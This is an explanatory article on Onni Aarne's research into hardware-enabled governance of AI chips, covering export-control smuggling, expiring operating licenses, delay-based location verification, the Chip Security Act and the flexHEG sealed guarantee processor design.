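# Onni Aarne on Hardware-Enabled Governance and Secure, Governable AI Chips

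## Aarne's work and the 2024 report on controls built into AI chips

Hardware-enabled governance means using AI chips to check, and in some designs enforce, rules about how people use them. These chips are specialized data center processors, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and a developer needs many thousands of them to train a leading AI model. Only a handful of companies design and make them. Chips are therefore one of the few inputs to AI that a government can count or stop at a border, since code and data are easy to copy. Onni Aarne is one of the researchers who have studied whether the chips could check or enforce some of these rules.

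Aarne has a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in data science from the University of Helsinki. He has worked on compute policy, which concerns access to AI chips, since 2022, first at the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities and then with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In 2026, the research training program MATS described him as IAPS's research lead for compute policy and said he was setting up a workstream there on "Institutional Resilience". IAPS's team page, *Compute Policy*, gives the same title, but his individual profile, *Onni Aarne*, still lists him as a consultant. His recent work focuses more on the danger that AI might concentrate power in very few hands.

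Aarne wrote nearly all his work on chips with co-authors. He wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it in January 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, followed the same year and is about working out a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a message. In August 2024, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out the design of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a sealed processor that checks how an AI chip is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applied the design to international security. These later papers take most of their vocabulary from the CNAS report.

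### The trouble with export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) argue that such controls must be very broad to work at all, and that broad controls hurt US chip firms, annoy partner countries and give foreign companies a reason to design their products without American parts. They don't object to the purpose of the controls.

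*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, 2024), a follow-up paper, explains why the problem gets worse over time. Exporters and officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip after it leaves the country or what that person does with it, so the rules apply to everyone in a given place. As chips and algorithms improve, a model with a particular dangerous capability takes fewer chips to build each year. A control meant to keep that capability out of reach must therefore keep widening, and it covers more harmless buyers each time.

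Enforcement is weak as well. Exporters check their customers against the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of barred organizations. Smugglers can set up a shell company that isn't on the list in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri describe a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

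AI chip smuggling still seemed limited when Aarne and his co-authors were writing. The report they cite on it, CNAS (2023), mentioned underground markets in Shenzhen and a video of someone with four Nvidia H100 chips, and guessed that the total was relatively small. Estimates for 2024 are much higher. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* counts six news outlets with independent evidence of large-scale smuggling, adding up to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in that year alone. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, puts the 2024 figure at 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion.

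Customs data give a rough cross-check for one smuggling route. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Two countries' trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it. The most recent estimate, from Grunewald (2026) in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, is that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Nvidia disputes the scale and calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

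Grunewald's figure combines smuggled chips, which are physically in China, with chips that Chinese companies rent remotely from data centers elsewhere, such as in Southeast Asia. The two problems call for different remedies. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean firm, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and checking where those chips are would not reveal a problem. To deal with rental, a regulator needs some influence over what the chip's owner does after the sale, which is closer to what the 2024 report describes.

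### Keys, firmware and attestation

The report proposes building secure mechanisms into chips or the hardware around them, an approach it calls on-chip governance. This approach uses a few standard components from computer security.

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components. Whoever controls it largely controls what the chip does, so chipmakers build their chips to accept only firmware they have signed. The manufacturer computes the signature from the code using a secret number, the private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to forge one. If anyone alters the code, the check fails. Chipmakers usually add rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an old version that has a genuine signature but a known security hole.

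The security module, a small dedicated processor on the chip, stores keys and runs these checks. It can also hold the chip's own private key, which lets the chip prove something about itself to someone far away, a process called remote attestation. In a typical version, the person checking sends the chip a fresh random number. The module computes a short fingerprint of the loaded firmware, signs it together with the random number, and returns the result. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't record an accurate answer and replay it later.

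A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine can't read or change. Combined with attestation, it lets a company prove a claim such as "this training run used this much computation" without handing over its code or data. All of this depends on the chip's private key staying secret, because an attacker who extracts the key can write a program that gives the same answers as the chip.

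None of these parts is new, and the authors rely on that fact in their argument. Apple uses them on the iPhone to keep unauthorized applications off. Google uses them to verify remotely that the chips in its data centers are uncompromised. Many multiplayer games use the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in the player's computer, to prevent cheating. Nvidia's data center GPUs already verify their firmware and protect against rollback, and they have had trusted execution environments since the H100 generation.

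The examples show that the functions work at very large scale. They are weaker evidence about security, because the attacker is different in each. Google holds the hardware in its own data centers and wants the check to succeed, while someone holding a chip under an export control regime may want it to fail. The iPhone is the closest comparison, since some owners do try to break its restrictions, and Chris Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who wrote a critique of the proposal, grants that its security module has largely held up. He adds that nobody has had as much reason to break into a phone as a state would have to break an export control.

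### What the security module would do

Aarne, Fist and Withers sketch an architecture in which every high-performance data center AI chip carries a hardened security module. It would work roughly like this:

1. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date.
2. Where the rules call for an operating license, the module checks that the chip has a current one, issued for that particular chip.
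3. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.
4. If both succeed, the chip runs. Its firmware, which outsiders now have reason to trust, can enforce limits on use and produce attestations.

The first step lets the manufacturer fix a flaw in the mechanism by publishing an update, which the owner must install for the chip to run. A regulator could also use a software update to change the rules on chips already in the field, without recalling hardware or drafting a new export regulation for each generation. This same power makes people worry about kill switches and back doors, and the report explicitly opposes both secret monitoring and hidden access.

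The report proposes these mechanisms for the data center chips that export controls already cover. Consumer graphics cards would get limited mechanisms at most, and only if the government also put them under export controls.

### Why the license expires

An operating license is a cryptographic key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If an exporter learned that a buyer had shipped its chips to China and sent them a "stop" signal, whoever held the chips could block it by unplugging the network cable or shielding the machine, and the chips would keep working.

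An expiring license reverses this. A chip that receives no renewal stops when its license lapses, so the owner gains nothing by cutting off its communications. The issuer can stop a chip by declining to renew its license, without having to find or reach it. Legitimate owners can still keep their machines offline because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes, someone can bring in the new license on a physical drive. The issuer can also ask for something in return for each renewal, such as a report on what the chip has been doing.

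The remaining weakness is delay. If licenses last 90 days, a chip that disappears the day after renewal would keep working for nearly three more months. Shorter licenses shorten the delay but make honest users more dependent on the issuer being available and prompt.

The 2024 report's summary does not give the details of the license, but later work has filled in many of them. A license can last for a fixed time or a fixed amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes three ways of cheating and a defense against each. An owner might forge a license, so the issuer signs the real ones and the chip stores the issuer's public key in tamper-resistant memory. An owner might reuse a license, so each new license has a higher serial number and the chip rejects old ones. An owner might also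 copy one license to many chips, so each license names a device ID that nobody can modify.

The remaining attacks target the system around the license. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), which works out a version for existing chips using only firmware, lists several. An attacker might run the chip in a way that skips the usage checks, or disable the part that halts it. Worse, an attacker might steal the regulator's private key and create valid licenses at will. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, so that stealing one key isn't enough. The manufacturer's key for signing firmware is just as sensitive, and an employee could steal it.

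### Three kinds of attacker

According to the report, how secure these controls need to be depends on who is attacking. It classifies attackers by how much they are willing to spend and whether they mind getting caught. Brass and Aarne reuse this classification in their location paper and add the protection needed against each class.

| Attacker | Behavior | Protection needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
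| Minimally adversarial | Spends little on attacks and badly wants to avoid discovery | Basic security measures | A US tech company under domestic regulation |
| Covertly adversarial | Will spend substantial sums, but still wants to avoid discovery | Exceptionally secure software or hardware, or both | A shell company, or a large firm with ties to a hostile government |
| Openly adversarial | Will spend very large sums and doesn't care who finds out | Provably secure software or hardware, or both | A rogue state or its intelligence agency |

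A tamper-evident chip, which shows permanent marks if someone opens it, is an obstacle to a covert attacker who expects an inspection and has something to lose if discovered. It doesn't stop an attacker who works openly, so the hardware must resist that attacker without relying on the threat of discovery.

The proposed rollout follows the same order. In the short term, chipmakers could send exported chips firmware updates containing an early form of operating license, tied to the terms of the export license. The proposal presents this as an extra precaution for chips that would be sold anyway to places with a high risk of diversion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates firmware-only licensing as very unlikely to hold against a state, though it suggests that on-site security cameras or similar measures might partly compensate. Tamper-evident hardware would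 come next, for buyers who will accept occasional inspections. Later generations of chips would move toward full tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less important.

The authors acknowledge the gap between the first stage and the last. They write that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri said the same of Nvidia's H100 at the end of 2024. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as open questions how secure the existing trusted execution environments on AI chips are, and how to reconcile tamper protection with the performance the chips must deliver.

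Rohlf develops this caveat into an argument about the cost of an attack. He thinks the most important question is whether breaking one chip breaks them all. If every module contains the same software flaw, an attacker can find it once and exploit it everywhere at almost no extra cost. If each chip instead holds a unique key that can only be extracted with custom equipment, the attacker has to pay again for every chip, and at some point it is cheaper to give up. He expects a state to buy chips in quantity to practice on, reverse-engineer the firmware, and target the engineers who wrote it.

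This seems the right test, and it favors hardware over firmware. It also suggests that a control doesn't have to be unbreakable, because it has mostly succeeded if a smuggler must spend weeks in a laboratory on each $50,000 chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes further in this direction, proposing thousands of small security blocks spread through the chip. Each block checks for authorization by itself, so an attacker can't bypass the control by defeating just one.

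Rohlf's other objection, which is harder to solve through engineering, is that the mechanism protects nothing unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because a determined buyer will choose chips without it. Aarne, Fist and Withers reply in effect that the supply chain is narrow, and that a few allied countries could agree to cover all cutting-edge chips. That is plausible for new chips, but it doesn't help with those already sold, and it depends on China's own chips staying well behind.

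### Timetable and recommendations

The report estimates that leading firms could build adequately secure hardware in 18 months to four years of involved technical work. Most of that time would go to tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing, since the authors think moderate effort would close the other gaps in current chips. If the firms had started when the report came out, the estimate would put completion between mid-2025 and the beginning of 2028.

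The report's recommendations are mainly about getting chip companies to start work on these mechanisms. It says the White House should issue an executive order creating a working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data center chips. The Commerce Department should offer "advance export market commitments", under which the government promises not to extend controls to new countries, or relaxes them for lower-risk customers in China, if a company builds in a specified set of security features. This would cost the Treasury nothing, and access to lost markets is worth a great deal to Nvidia and its competitors. The government should also pay outsiders to attack the chips, through red-teaming, bug bounties and a public prize for finding holes in current hardware, and grant export licenses for riskier destinations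 only as the features are shown to work. The report also recommends that NIST fund and coordinate research outside the big chip companies (on tamper-proof enclosures, for example), that the government coordinate with allies, and that chip firms act early.

There is little on record since then. In July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee asked the Commerce Department to report on whether on-chip mechanisms for export control were feasible. The NIST-led group seems never to have formed, and in December 2024 Fist, Burga and Chilukuri were still asking for NIST standards, research funding and bug bounties.

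Export market commitments came closest to adoption. In early 2025 the Commerce Department required applicants for one type of export authorization to be able to verify that chips had stayed in the intended country. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* calls this the most concrete case of such a policy so far. But the authorization was part of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

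Then in January 2026, the department formally opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The H200 is from the same generation as the H100 and has the same weakness to physical attack. The government thus gave away part of what the report had wanted it to trade for better security.

Congress may still impose a version of the idea. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it is one of three chip-security bills that could be included in the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes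 the mechanism's definition from the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The definition is loose, and would let the Commerce Department choose among software, firmware, hardware and periodic audits at the buyer's site. A chip could therefore satisfy the law without the kind of security module that Aarne, Fist and Withers describe, and without any operating license.

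## Checking where a chip is by timing its replies

A location check is one of the mechanisms the Chip Security Act would allow, and it needs less new hardware than anything else Aarne has proposed. In their 2024 location paper, Brass and Aarne argue that existing AI chips could probably support this check after a firmware update. The chip would show roughly where it is by replying to a message from a server at a known place. The reply can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

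### Three families of method

Brass and Aarne group methods of locating a device by the source of the evidence. In asset-reported methods, the device works out its own position, usually from GPS satellites, and sends it to whoever is checking. Topology-based methods use information about the networks around the device, such as its internet address or which cell towers and wifi routers are within range. Delay-based methods time the messages between the device and a set of trusted servers, called landmarks.

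| Method | Typical precision | Resistance to faking | Practical drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-reported (GPS) | 3–100 m | Poor: researchers faked a GPS signal for about $200 | Satellite signals often don't get into data centers |
| Topology-based | 50–500 m in cities | Poor: a researcher faked a location for under $120 | Usually needs an antenna on the chip |
| Delay-based | 10–1,000 km | Better, though a skilled attacker can distort the timing | Needs a network of secure landmarks |

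The more precise ways of locating a chip are easier to fake. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a receiver can't distinguish a satellite's signal from a fake one sent by a nearby transmitter. Researchers at the University of Texas once used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without triggering any alarms on its instruments. Receivers that resist spoofing tend to need extra antennas or gyroscopes, and encrypted GPS signals are reserved for the military.

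GPS might still be good enough for an owner who has little to gain from cheating and fears discovery, but not for a smuggler. The authors prefer measuring delay because export controls mostly depend on which country a chip is in, so an enforcement agency can give up a lot of precision in exchange for security.

### From milliseconds to kilometers

The paper leaves the details of the protocol open, but a basic version would go like this:

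1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature, as in other kinds of remote attestation.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The landmark halves the round-trip time and converts the result into a maximum distance.
5. If no banned territory lies within that distance of the landmark, the chip passes. Otherwise another landmark can try, or officials can investigate.

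In this version only the landmark needs an accurate clock, which avoids having to trust the chip's own. The conversion in step 4 is

D = 200 × T

where D is the maximum distance in kilometers and T is the one-way time in milliseconds. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Detours, congestion and the time the chip spends signing all make T longer, so they make the chip look farther away than it is.

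Brass and Aarne illustrate this with real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. In their first case, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and its messages take 4.665 ms to reach Osaka. The chip can therefore be at most 933 km away, which rules out China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the time rises to 24.24 ms and the limit to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius covers most of China, so the chip fails the check.

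Failing the timing check doesn't prove that the chip is in China. Shanghai is about 1,400 km from Osaka, and the rest of the 4,848 km comes from the route the messages take. Network routes can be very indirect. The paper gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart.

The Tokyo chip passes only narrowly, since the nearest corner of China is roughly 960 km from Osaka. The narrow margin matters because signals can travel faster than the assumed 200 km per millisecond. Radio and laser links can be faster than fiber, and the only physical limit is the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. The paper doesn't rework its example at that speed, but 300 × 4.665 gives a distance of about 1,400 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka includes part of northeastern China and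 reaches about as far as Shanghai, so the chip would fail the test even though it is in Tokyo.

The paper warns about this kind of error, which it calls a false negative. After some experiments with real timings, the authors thought the vacuum limit might fail honest chips more than half the time. A stricter speed limit requires more landmarks. A landmark in Tokyo itself would fix the example, and the authors recommend roughly one for each major city or subregion in East Asia.

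### How an owner could cheat

How much an attacker can achieve depends on what the check is for. Locating a chip with no prior idea of where it is requires combining its distances from several landmarks. With excellent coverage, the best algorithms have a median error below 10 km, which could help a regulator spot large undeclared clusters of chips. Showing only that a chip is not in a banned country is much easier, because a single landmark can prove it if it is close enough to the chip.

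Added delay is a serious problem for the harder task. An owner who slows every reply enlarges the region where the chip might be, and one who slows replies to certain landmarks can move the estimated location. Brass and Aarne cite Gill and colleagues (2010), who shifted an apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of going undetected. Suppose a Russian company has a chip in Kaliningrad and says it is in Gdansk, about 100 km away in Poland. Slower replies would make both cities possible, and that would satisfy a regulator who asks only whether the claimed location is plausible. If the regulator instead fails any reply slower than a set maximum, delaying replies doesn't help the company.

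Faster private links have the opposite effect. A company can lease dark fiber (unused capacity in existing cables) to avoid the detours and congestion of the public internet. When a regulator is trying to locate a chip from scratch, the faster replies can shift the estimated location toward the landmarks and make the wrong answer look more certain.

The authors' worry that dark fiber could also defeat the anti-smuggling check seems overstated, at least for their own formula, which already assumes a direct cable with no delays. Over a straight fiber, a message from Shanghai would take almost 7 ms to reach Osaka, and a chip must answer in under about 4.8 ms to rule out China. The danger is greater if the operators relax the limit so that chips that are where they should be don't fail. A radio or laser link could in principle beat even the strict limit, though switching between fiber and radio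 at each end would use up some of the time saved.

An attacker who takes over a landmark can make it report any response time. The paper cites Jiang and colleagues (2021), who found that attackers controlling a third of the landmarks could move the estimated location by about 700 km. For the narrower check, a single corrupted landmark might be enough if no other is close enough to contradict it. But the operators can keep all the landmarks for that check outside the banned countries, whereas precise location would benefit from landmarks inside China, where Chinese agents could most easily take them over.

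A stolen key defeats both kinds of check, because a decoy computer in Malaysia could use a copy of it to answer challenges itself while the real chip is anywhere else. Without the key, the decoy would have to forward each challenge to the real chip, and the extra travel time would reveal that the chip was farther away. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia puts the key on the chip, where extracting it takes highly specialized tools. FlexHEG designs would add a sealed enclosure around the chip.

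Brass and Aarne accept that a determined government could get past their system, but argue that an imperfect check still catches people, just as a spam filter is worth having even though it misses some spam. A smuggler who wants to stay hidden has to produce believable timings for every chip at every check, and one mistake could expose a whole supply chain. A central registry of who owns each chip and where it should be would make this harder, because the smuggler would then need chips registered close to their real location. Even a state that doesn't mind being caught would have to pay for the deception and keep it working.

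This argument is reasonable for smugglers who rely on shell companies and false paperwork, but it is weaker once the chip has arrived. A smuggler can then disconnect the chip from the landmarks, and officials will know that something is wrong but not where the chip went. The chip will keep running unless it also needs an operating license.

### Replacing the key with a fingerprint

One possible answer to key theft is to identify the chip by something nobody can copy. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose using the tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same model.

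The method fingerprints a GPU by comparing how quickly its processing units reach a shared counter. An H200, like other GPUs, contains many of these units, called streaming multiprocessors. One thread on each unit reads the counter and adds one to it, and the program records the value that each thread reads. These values show the order in which the threads reached the counter, which differs slightly from chip to chip. Many rounds of this produce a long list of numbers that serves as the fingerprint.

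The fingerprint has to change with each check, because the owner could record a fixed one and replay it. The program therefore takes a random number, or seed, that determines which threads race and how long each waits before starting. Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. Later, a landmark would send a seed it had not used before, compare the reply with the stored fingerprint for that seed, and time the reply.

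Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

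This result is promising, but the sample was small. Picking one chip out of 24 is far easier than picking one out of hundreds of thousands, and a larger system would probably need more fingerprints per chip, according to the paper. The paper also does not establish whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes in temperature, or whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to forge its fingerprint.

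Timing may be the hardest part. The experiment tested whether a chip could be identified, not whether it could be located, and each run took about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough for a message to travel an extra 2,900 km each way through fiber. Tee and Happel recognize that overclocking or better code could save time in this way. Until the program is much shorter, or its fastest possible running time is known very precisely, a fingerprint can help identify which chip replied but is little use for locating it.

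### What the landmarks would cost

In their 2024 paper, Brass and Aarne estimate that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. They think several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to check that chips are outside banned countries. Their "extremely tentative" figures are $1,500 to $3,000 to install each landmark server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At those prices, 50 landmarks would cost between about $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years.

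A later estimate is much higher. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* credits IAPS with an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5–12.5 million annually. The article gives no breakdown, so explaining the difference is partly guesswork. The number of servers probably reflects a more ambitious network. Transformer describes landmarks near major data centers around the world, while the 2024 estimate assumes only a few for each region far from any restricted country, such as South America. AI Frontiers likewise says that good accuracy worldwide would take under 500 landmarks, and that a network focused on the countries where smuggling is most likely could be smaller. The difference in price per server is harder to explain. The 2024 figures cover an ordinary server, data center fees and maintenance,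 and the later one may include more security and staff.

Neither estimate is large for a government or for Nvidia. Even $12.5 million a year is about 0.25% of the lowest value given earlier for the chips smuggled to China in 2024, and renting existing cloud servers might reduce the cost. Investigating chips that fail the checks, many of which are where their owners say they are, could be a more important cost, as could any sales that chipmakers lose because customers dislike the checks.

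### Nvidia's position

A delay-based check has been demonstrated on real AI chips at least once. Transformer reports that one worked on Nvidia H100s, using servers from Google Cloud Run, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also mentions an H100 demonstration. This is good evidence that the basic exchange works on chips already in use. It doesn't show how often chips in their declared locations would fail the check in a worldwide system, or how well the check would resist attempts to fool it.

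According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had said by May 2025 that a system for sending limited data on a chip's location and configuration was technically feasible. In December 2025 the company announced optional software that lets customers monitor their GPUs, including their location. A smuggler can decline to install it, so it would do little for enforcement unless the government required something like it.

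The industry opposes a legal requirement. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade groups in asking Congress to fully review technical feasibility before legislating. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

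Foster's account and the association's objection could both be right. Chips can clearly be made to answer a timed message, and they already hold the necessary key. Brass and Aarne's own experiments suggest it is less certain that a system could reliably tell smuggled chips from legitimate ones with bad network connections. The differing timelines could also both be right. Critics say that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, but a firmware update avoids most of that, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months.

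The commercial objection is that foreign customers won't trust chips that report to an American server, and may turn to Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure. A delay-based check reveals only a chip's rough location and gives no access to its data, but this may not reassure a buyer who can't verify the firmware. Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund think the checks would increase exports overall, because officials could approve sales they would otherwise block as too risky.

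### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House six days later. The bill has since become less strict. Cotton's version gave exporters 180 days to equip chips with location verification. It also required them to tell the Commerce Department about any chip that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. An August 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) still required location verification but extended the deadline to a year.

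The version from March 2026 drops that requirement. As Rehman quotes it, the mechanism must make it possible to verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and the Commerce Department could accept periodic audits instead of timed messages. Rehman objects that nothing in the text makes these audits random or unannounced, so an owner could move equipment before the inspectors came. The smuggler with the Malaysian shell company could have passed such an audit. Regular timed checks would have worked better, since the chips would have failed them or stopped replying soon after leaving for China.

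Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

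On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to include the act and two other chip bills in the defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that Congress could release the defense bill within days. As of December 5, 2026, the act was not yet law.

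## FlexHEG: a sealed processor that checks how a chip is used

The flexHEG is designed to check how an AI chip is used, whereas a location check can only show where the chip is. It puts a small second processor beside the AI chip and seals both in a protective casing. The second processor signs statements about the chip's work, such as how much computation went into a model. Outsiders could verify these statements without seeing the developer's code, data or model.

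### From davidad's concept to a three-part series

The original concept came from David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known as "davidad". *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, set two main requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Decision-makers should also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

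The interim report followed the same month with a first design. James Petrie and Aarne wrote it with Nora Ammann and Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA then commissioned a longer study, which appeared in three parts in April 2025. All four wrote Part I, an overview titled *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Petrie and Aarne wrote Part II, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), on the engineering, and Part III, on international security.

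Dalrymple's original version was more ambitious than the one in the series. Each device would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself, have no software bugs, and be impossible to tamper with. No authority would need to receive reports from the chips or even know who owned them. In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple pointed to HACMS, a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. He divided the feasibility question into six smaller problems and said not all of them were completely solved.

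Part I concludes that early versions probably can't achieve this. Many safety properties are too vague for a chip to check automatically. Nobody could justify trusting a new device completely before it had been widely used, so inspectors would need to examine some devices, which would require a register of owners and locations. Part I therefore widens the definition to include devices that verify claims but don't enforce anything.

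### The guarantee processor and the enclosure

The guarantee processor observes the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip, and some of the chip's internal state. It runs the code that checks claims or rules, encrypts outgoing data, and signs results with a private key. It can be much smaller than the AI chip because it only has to check samples of the work. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It could then repeat randomly selected calculations and compare the answers with the AI chip's.

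A small processor is also easier to audit. Its design and code would be open source, so rival governments could compare them with scans of randomly chosen devices. As further protection against a hidden back door, each device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree.

The secure enclosure keeps attackers from reading the keys or rewiring the connections. In one version, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and drilling through it changes its electrical resistance. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and unusual temperatures, and a battery keeps them working if someone cuts the power.

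If the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secret data, including the signing key, so that nobody can use the key to sign false claims. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses or releasing a damaging voltage from capacitors. A more experimental option is to ignite a layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, on the chip's surface. The design in Part I keeps the self-destruct trigger separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

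How strong the enclosure must be depends on the claim being checked. For a developer's claim that last year's training run stayed under a limit, tamper evidence is enough, as long as inspectors can examine the devices and reject the record if they find signs of tampering.

A promise about future use is harder to secure. A government that promises to keep its chips under a limit may later break that promise openly, and then marks on the casing won't deter it. Erasing the signing key won't stop it either, because the chip can still train models without the key. So the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before the attacker can disconnect the guarantee processor.

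### The interlock and the network card

A guarantee processor that only takes measurements from outside the main data path could receive false data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an "interlock", a component on that path. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer the processor can read. The processor can then block data as well as record it, and auditors need to know less about the AI chip's internal design.

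The interlock also shows how data moves between chips, which reveals when a chip is part of an enormous training run. Viewed alone, that chip may appear only to be multiplying matrices, as it would in many harmless jobs.

Petrie and Aarne's favored retrofit modifies or replaces the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. Modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption hardware, and they can read an AI chip's memory directly. Data center operators can also fit cards from a different manufacturer, as Amazon does in its version of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Amazon already uses network cards as a security boundary in its Nitro system.

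However, GPUs in the same NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, a faster connection that bypasses the network card. A card-based interlock would therefore probably need an enclosure around the whole rack, or would have to rely on reading the GPUs' memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake those readings. Large cloud companies would also have to replace some of their own networking and encryption systems, which would be expensive.

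### Four ways to add it

The network card is one example of retrofitting. Part II compares it with three other routes.

| Route | Speed | Security | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | Slowest: 1–4 years to change all leading designs, then years to displace older chips | Best, especially on the main chip itself | Needs extensive help from chipmakers |
| Retrofitted hardware | Perhaps 2–4 years if integration is easy | Depends heavily on the enclosure, since attackers may be able to separate the added parts | Needs a secure supply chain and help from data center operators |
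| Firmware | Faster, with no new hardware | Limited by existing chips; a well-timed voltage glitch can defeat the signature check | Manufacturers must write or sign the update |
| Software | Fastest | Weak against an owner with physical access | Cannot stop the owner from running other software |

Firmware and software would work better together. The issuer of a firmware-based operating license could make each renewal depend on evidence from software running in a trusted execution environment.

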